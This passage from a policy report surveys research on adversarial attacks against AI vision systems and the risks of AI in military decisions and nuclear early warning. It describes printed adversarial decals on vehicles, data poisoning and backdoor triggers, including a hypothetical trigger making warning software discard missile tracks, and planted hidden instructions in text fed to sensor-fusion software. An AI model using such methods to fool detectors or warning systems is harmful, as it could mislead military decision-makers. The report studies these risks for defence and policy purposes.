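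*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already reported better results from better-prepared attackers. They put printed patches on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average confidence that a car was there fell to between 20% and 75% of its usual level. The attackers had full knowledge of the detector and had optimised the patches on photographs of the same street and car park, at roughly the size the patches would have in the picture. An army that doesn't know which drone will fly over, or how high, has none of these advantages.

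Lowering a car's score also doesn't necessarily hide it from the detector. A car that normally scores 0.9 and keeps 75% of that score will still pass the detector's threshold of 0.5.

The table of physical results in Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) repeats figures from Du and colleagues, which it credits to their paper, so it is not evidence of a second success. Woo and Lee's digital results are new and raise a doubt about the earlier field test. A roof patch of random colours cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, and an optimised one cut it to 6%. Du and colleagues compared cars carrying optimised patches with bare cars, so part of the effect they measured may have come from covering the roof, regardless of the pattern.

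Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) included that comparison in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. In a simulated city, they placed two-metre decals on vehicles, using only colours their printer could reproduce. Against four detectors, the optimised decal never beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. It did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Seen from almost directly above, the decal succeeded against one of these models 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. The desert drone mostly flew at about twice that height.

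They then printed the decal for die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from close up, to match the view of a real vehicle from a drone. In 21 pairs of pictures at heights within the simulated range, the decal never succeeded. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

at 95% confidence. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test could not show that physical decals do worse than simulated ones. Their one success came at the closest distance, outside that range.

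*VFACamou* (2026) reports that patterned clothing made several detectors less likely to find people in drone pictures. But *ColorFD* (2026), a paper on attacks against detectors for aerial and satellite images, still describes making attacks both strong and physically feasible as a primary challenge. None of the vehicle tests covered here shows a printed patch hiding a full-size vehicle from higher than 60 metres, let alone from orbit.

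### From a flaw to a usable attack

The desert test shows that an attacker who has found a flaw in a model may still have a lot of work to do. The attacker needs a pattern that survives printing, distance and weather, and that works better than the alternatives. Hartnett and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a sheet over the sign or knock it down. Ordinary camouflage is the obvious alternative to a patch on a launcher, but they did not test the two against each other. The experiment means that policymakers shouldn't treat the triceratops example as a measure of how exposed a surveillance drone is, though it doesn't contradict *Hacking AI*.

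The result does not show that models are safe from an attacker who can alter images after the camera has taken them. Shrestha and colleagues tested attacks on 24 simulated pictures. A single printable decal, designed to work on every vehicle, defeated the segmentation model in 10 of them. When they optimised a separate patch for each picture, all 24 attacks succeeded, but only someone who can edit the pictures can tailor patches this way. Hartnett and colleagues thought an intruder with that much access would usually have more destructive options. They noted an exception, where one service collects images and sends them to another for analysis, and the attacker alters them on the way.

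The desert test did not cover data poisoning either. The trigger for a backdoor could in principle be a large, simple shape that a camera can still resolve from high altitude.

### The 2023 workshop report

In July 2022 CSET and a Stanford University programme on technology and governance held a workshop for security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials. The workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, appeared in April 2023. In it, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) complained that much research assumes an attacker can change individual pixels, which may be unrealistic, while likelier attacks get too little attention. They wanted machine learning researchers to work with cybersecurity practitioners on more realistic threat models, which describe what an attacker knows, wants and can access.

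They had little evidence of real attacks to guide them. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, keeps a list of attacks on AI systems. As of September 2022, only one case on it looked like a genuine attack of a kind researchers study, in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. Musser and colleagues thought the list was probably a severe undercount, because companies don't like to publicise such incidents and have no trusted forum for sharing them. Participants expected attacks to become more common wherever they offered money or strategic advantage.

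The workshop also considered whether AI flaws need their own procedures for handling them. The software industry gives each known flaw a public identifier, scores its severity, and asks whoever finds one to keep quiet until the supplier has a fix. Participants thought these procedures were broad enough for many AI flaws and saw no case for a separate system. The procedures suit AI flaws imperfectly, though, because many have no simple fix. It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. For example, sunglasses make face recognition harder, but that isn't necessarily a flaw in the system.

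Workshop participants disagreed about whether a flaw that nobody can fix should stay secret for longer than one that can be fixed, and they did not settle the question. One argued that it should, because publishing it only helps attackers. Another replied that a quiet period is meant to give the supplier time to write a fix, so if no fix is coming, users should hear about the flaw promptly and be able to protect themselves. The second argument seems stronger where users have a way to do that, such as adding a human check.

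The report advised against changing the law for now. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends heavily on unauthorised access, and someone who sticks tape on a stop sign hasn't accessed anything. But Musser and colleagues feared that a new offence of "AI hacking" would cover too much, a complaint critics have long made about the existing Act. They thought that other laws, such as those against endangerment and wire fraud, probably cover the harmful cases already, and preferred to see how the courts handled those cases.

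### Managing the risk without a robust model

Two months later, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies shouldn't pay for hardened models. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model, and the hardened model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Companies can make attacks rarer with cheaper measures, such as restricting who may query the model, having people check a random sample of its answers, or retraining it every few months so that an attacker's work goes out of date. This argument is close to Lohn's case for system-level defence, but it also considers cost.

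Their reasoning about the price is simple enough to write down. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary mistake. Leaving training costs aside, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting in exchange for a hardened model is

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If an attack does no more harm than any other mistake, k is 1 and the formula reduces to z = pA. With a 95% accurate model and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. The hardened ImageNet models that Bunzel compared with ordinary ones had lost 8.5 points on average.

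The answer depends heavily on k. If a successful attack does a thousand times the damage of an ordinary mistake, and one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss is about 8.6 points and hardening is just about worthwhile. Even this overstates the case for hardening, because the formula assumes that hardened models handle attacks as well as they handle ordinary inputs, which has not been true so far.

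Raff and colleagues dismissed some threats too quickly. They rated poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with limited knowledge of the system, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that 250 documents can backdoor a language model. But they made an exception to their advice for governments, whose adversaries include other states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once, and for the companies that supply governments. They wrote that these organisations should identify which of their models are most at risk, harden those models, and change the procedures around them.

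## Military decisions and nuclear early warning, 2023 to 2026

A wrong label on a drone picture does harm only if somebody acts on it. Hoffman and Kim (2023) examined that next step in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a policy brief CSET published in March 2023. They asked how a technical failure in AI could make a crisis or a war between states worse.

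They described three routes to escalation. In accidental escalation, one side attacks the other's AI, or uses AI in an attack, and systems fail in unplanned ways. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on bad information from an AI that is insecure, badly trained or unsuited to its task. In deliberate escalation, a government discovers that someone has tampered with one of its AI systems. It can no longer be sure that its most important forces work or would survive an attack, and if war already looks close, it may choose to escalate.

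Discovering a backdoor can lead a government to escalate deliberately even if the model has never given a wrong answer. Hoffman and Kim wrote before TrojAI's final report, but the programme's results make this risk look greater, because a government that finds a backdoor in one model has no reliable test to show that its other models are clean.

Hoffman and Kim wanted militaries to set requirements for each mission, including measures of the AI's confidence and safeguards that detect tampering. They wanted AI to answer narrow questions and people to judge what an enemy intends, and they suggested ruling AI out of some areas altogether. They also wanted senior decision-makers to help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise a failure. Their diplomatic recommendations were that the United States explain its safeguards, work on shared ones with other countries, encourage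 China to take similar precautions, and refrain from attacking rivals' AI where the risk of escalation is significant.

Lohn had also advised against such attacks in 2020, but mainly because the United States had the most to lose. A promise of restraint is hard to check. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argued that limits on AI in nuclear forces would be unverifiable because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running. A promise not to tamper with a rival's AI has the further problem that the victim may not notice the tampering for years, as happened at Juniper Networks.

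The brief's executive summary covers military decisions in general and does not mention nuclear early warning. Lohn is named on an August workshop paper by Booth, Brundage and colleagues (2023), which listed accidents and inadvertent escalation among the ways large general-purpose models could undermine state security.

CSET returned to military decisions in April 2025 with *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner et al., 2025), written for commanders who decide matters such as logistics and artillery targets rather than national strategy. The paper distinguished predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, but it can't remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do next, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin won't reveal the result of the next one. Data on war are also scarce, and enemies hide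 or falsify what they can.

Their other main concern was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own senses, which researchers have documented among users of the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems. They advised commanders to limit when and where units may use such software, train and examine operators, recertify units regularly, appoint an officer for responsible AI, and record failures. CSET's researchers also support some military uses of AI. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) urged the armed forces to use it for ammunition resupply and for planning air sorties. They cited an Army corps that, with AI, needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

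In early warning, physics can establish whether an object is a missile and where it will land, but whether a launch is the start of a nuclear war also depends on politics. Agahi (2026) similarly argued in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI may detect launches well and still lack the context to judge whether they are a threat.

### AI in today's warning systems

Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. A Federation of American Scientists memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, says that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas that include early warning sensors, but it doesn't name a system.

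The best-documented American project is a filter for false missile tracks. According to Space Systems Command, which develops and buys equipment for the US Space Force, personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That is about five real events a month. Staff have to rule out the rest, and very few of these false tracks can ever reach a president.

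The defence company Northrop Grumman developed machine learning software that removes 80% of the false tracks from one group of infrared warning satellites, as Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. At that rate, about 240 false tracks would remain for every real event. The software considers an object's speed, shape and altitude, and C4ISRNET reported that the company was aiming to deliver it in early 2025. The share of real missiles the software wrongly dismisses matters at least as much as the 80% figure, because a filter can remove more false tracks by dismissing more of the doubtful cases.

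In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) invited companies to propose a more ambitious system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports on space and missile threats, and make the result available within five seconds of the data arriving. In its notice, DIU does not present the software as a nuclear warning system, though it would cover missile threats.

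Several of the requirements resemble CSET's earlier recommendations. The software must give confidence scores, show where its data came from, and come with documentation of the training data. It must also contain no known software flaws rated critical or high. That rule would exclude software with a flaw like the 2019 NumPy vulnerability, but a backdoor hidden in a model's parameters would not normally appear on a list of known flaws. The software's alerts may go to an analyst who decides, to a person who only supervises, or directly into an automated process.

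Much less is public about Russia and China. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, an April 2023 study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues thought it likely that Russia, China and the United States would all explore nuclear uses of AI. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, an article carried by the site Kritik Bakis, cites experts who believe that Russia and China already use AI in command and control. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation and remove the human factor from military decisions. The statement is evidence of ambition but doesn't show what Russia has built.

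*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) described Russia's best-known automated system, the Soviet-built Perimeter, which is older than modern machine learning. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Researchers disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed.

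### From the sensor to the president

The details of real warning systems are secret, so any account of how an enemy might attack one is an inference from CSET's general findings. In simplified form, information passes from sensors to software, then to an operator, and finally to a national leader.

An early warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and a radar later picks up echoes from the missile itself. To spoof the satellite, or feed it false signals, an attacker needs a heat source that is as bright as a rocket and moves like one, which may in practice mean launching a rocket. Radar is easier to spoof because a transmitter can send back false echoes, but their timing has to fit a believable flight path. Spoofing either sensor would cause a false alarm. An attacker who wants the defender to miss a real attack would do better to jam or dazzle the sensor, though the staff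 would probably notice and might treat the loss of the sensor as a warning. All of these attacks would work against a system with no machine learning.

An attacker could also target the software that sorts missiles from other objects. To hide a real attack by evasion, the attacker has to make a missile look like one of the false tracks the software throws away. This is probably harder than fooling the drone in the desert test, because from a satellite about 36,000 kilometres up, a missile's exhaust is little more than a point of light, with no room for a printed pattern. The attacker could change the brightness of the exhaust or the missile's path, but either change also affects whether the missile reaches its target. Causing a false alarm by evasion looks easier, since fires and reflections already produce false tracks by accident, but staff are most used to dismissing single odd tracks.

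Data poisoning requires access at an earlier stage. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a model on simulated nuclear missile attacks because there are no real ones on record. That would make the simulation's writers part of the machine learning supply chain, along with the supplier of any pretrained model. Someone who planted a backdoor there could try to cause either a false alarm or a missed attack. The most useful backdoor to an aggressor would make the software discard any track that carried the trigger. The aggressor would still have to display the trigger to the satellite at the right moment, perhaps as a sequence of flashes, and could hardly test it beforehand without risking discovery.

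Software that combines many sources, like the system DIU wants, may be easier for an enemy to reach. If it takes in news or intercepted messages as well as radar data, an enemy can plant text for it without access to a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' memo lists hidden instructions in a model's input as one way to hijack decision tools. Planted text could make the software interpret a test launch as hostile or an attack as an exercise, though it is unlikely to make a false missile appear on a radar screen.

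An attacker can manipulate the operator without access to the software. Operators may learn to ignore a real alarm after many false ones. They may also stop checking the system's answers after a long run of correct ones, which helps an attacker who has found a way to cause one wrong answer.

The leader sees a summary at the end of the chain. Lin imagined a fully automated system that takes in the sensor data and gives the leader a confident recommendation. The leader still makes the decision, so a person is formally in control. But that person has only the information the software supplies, and any error made earlier in the chain reaches them uncorrected.

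### When two sensors make the same mistake

Lohn trusted system-level defence, which in a warning system largely means comparing independent sensors. An illustrative calculation shows how much this defence depends on the sensors being independent. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any real system.

Suppose each of two sensors gives a wrong report with probability p = 0.01. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as a common pretrained model, which makes both fail together. Writing β for that tenth:

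P(both wrong) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

That is about eleven times higher. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause, so improving each sensor separately or buying a third that uses the same pretrained model would help very little. A third sensor would cut the chance of total failure to one in a million if the errors were independent, but the shared cause keeps it at about one in a thousand.

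The rule for combining the sensors also affects which errors are likely. If staff raise the alarm only when both sensors report a missile, a false alarm requires both to be wrong, but a single error is enough to miss an attack. Even if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one sensor misses the attack is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If staff raise the alarm when either sensor reports a missile, the risks are reversed. With only two sensors, no simple rule of this kind protects against both types of error.

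An infrared satellite and a radar are unlikely to share an image model, but they may well share the software that combines their reports, and a failure there affects the reports from both. Something similar happened in November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. Comparing the sensors with one another would not have exposed the mistake, because a realistic training tape supplies the data that all of them would produce in an attack. Lin argued that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one.

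A deliberate attacker makes the risk higher than any choice of β suggests. The figure of 0.01 is an average over ordinary conditions, but an attacker looks for the conditions in which the sensors fail. If both sensors use a model with a backdoor that works nine times out of ten, both will be wrong nine times out of ten once the trigger appears, however well they did in testing. The attacker may also wait for a crisis in which leaders already expect an attack.

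### Reasons to doubt the danger

Attacks on machine learning could affect nuclear decisions even if warning systems contain little of it and run on well-isolated networks. Many American nuclear command systems began as analogue equipment and are only now going digital, as Hays (2026) noted in *On the Precipice*. Isolation stops many remote intruders, but it doesn't stop a signal that comes in through the sensor, or a backdoor that was in the model before anyone installed it. Nuclear decisions also draw on ordinary military intelligence. The Arms Control Association, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warned that image recognition and language models with no formal nuclear role can still influence what leaders believe.

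Human judgement is another safeguard, and the usual example is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw a report of five incoming American missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that he doubted the United States would begin a war with only five, and knew the system was new and relatively untested. He decided it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

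Petrov's two reasons both came from outside the sensor data. He is a good example of an independent check, but such a check requires an officer who has other knowledge and distrusts the machine enough to use it. Horowitz worried that a country that fully trusted its AI might employ fewer officers like Petrov, or that a future officer in his position might defer to a system with a better record. An enemy who knew Petrov's reasoning would simulate more than five missiles when faking an attack.

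A harder objection to answer is that a state has very little reason to cause a false alarm, because a nuclear rival that believes it is under attack may respond with real missiles. This removes much of the danger from spoofing, but two cases remain. A state planning a first strike has a motive to make its rival's warning system miss the attack, and a third party might want two other countries to fight. Horowitz counted third parties among those who might hack or spoof an early warning algorithm, though they would usually have fewer resources than a major power.

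A state might also damage a rival's warning system without meaning to threaten its nuclear forces. Lin imagined an AI authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, their owner could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. This scenario resembles Hoffman and Kim's accidental route, and it could occur without AI in the nuclear system.

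AI may also reduce false alarms. Agahi suggested that it could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or notice readings that point to a faulty sensor, which would have been useful in 1983. Horowitz added that faster detection could give a leader more time to think. He also argued that armed forces want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them, so the worst designs are the least likely to be built. He thought the danger was greatest when a state doubts that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because that state has the strongest reason to hand decisions to fast machines.

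Horowitz concluded that there is no empirical evidence to settle the matter. A good operating record is also weak evidence that a filter is secure. Ordinary operation shows the filter's effect on accidental false alarms several thousand times a month, but it may not show how the filter behaves against a capable enemy until that enemy uses the attack.

### What the rules on human control cover

The United States says it will keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Defense Department made this commitment in 2022. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated it to the Senate in March 2025 and said the command would also use AI to speed up human decisions. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should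 control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin's survey of these pledges includes none from Russia.

Lin doubted whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early warning data. The word "informing" suggests that the American version does, but that version doesn't specify what the human must do. Someone who approves each of the software's assessments without any other source of information might satisfy it.

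Congress set out a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. As Hays summarises it, AI should not compromise those safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry it out. This mostly concerns what happens after a president decides, whereas a false warning does its harm before that. The security policy that Congress ordered in December 2025, which must address data poisoning in all the department's AI, is probably more relevant to warning software.

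The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons leaves a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends a course of action. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the next defence bill in June 2026 to keep humans in charge of lethal force. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.
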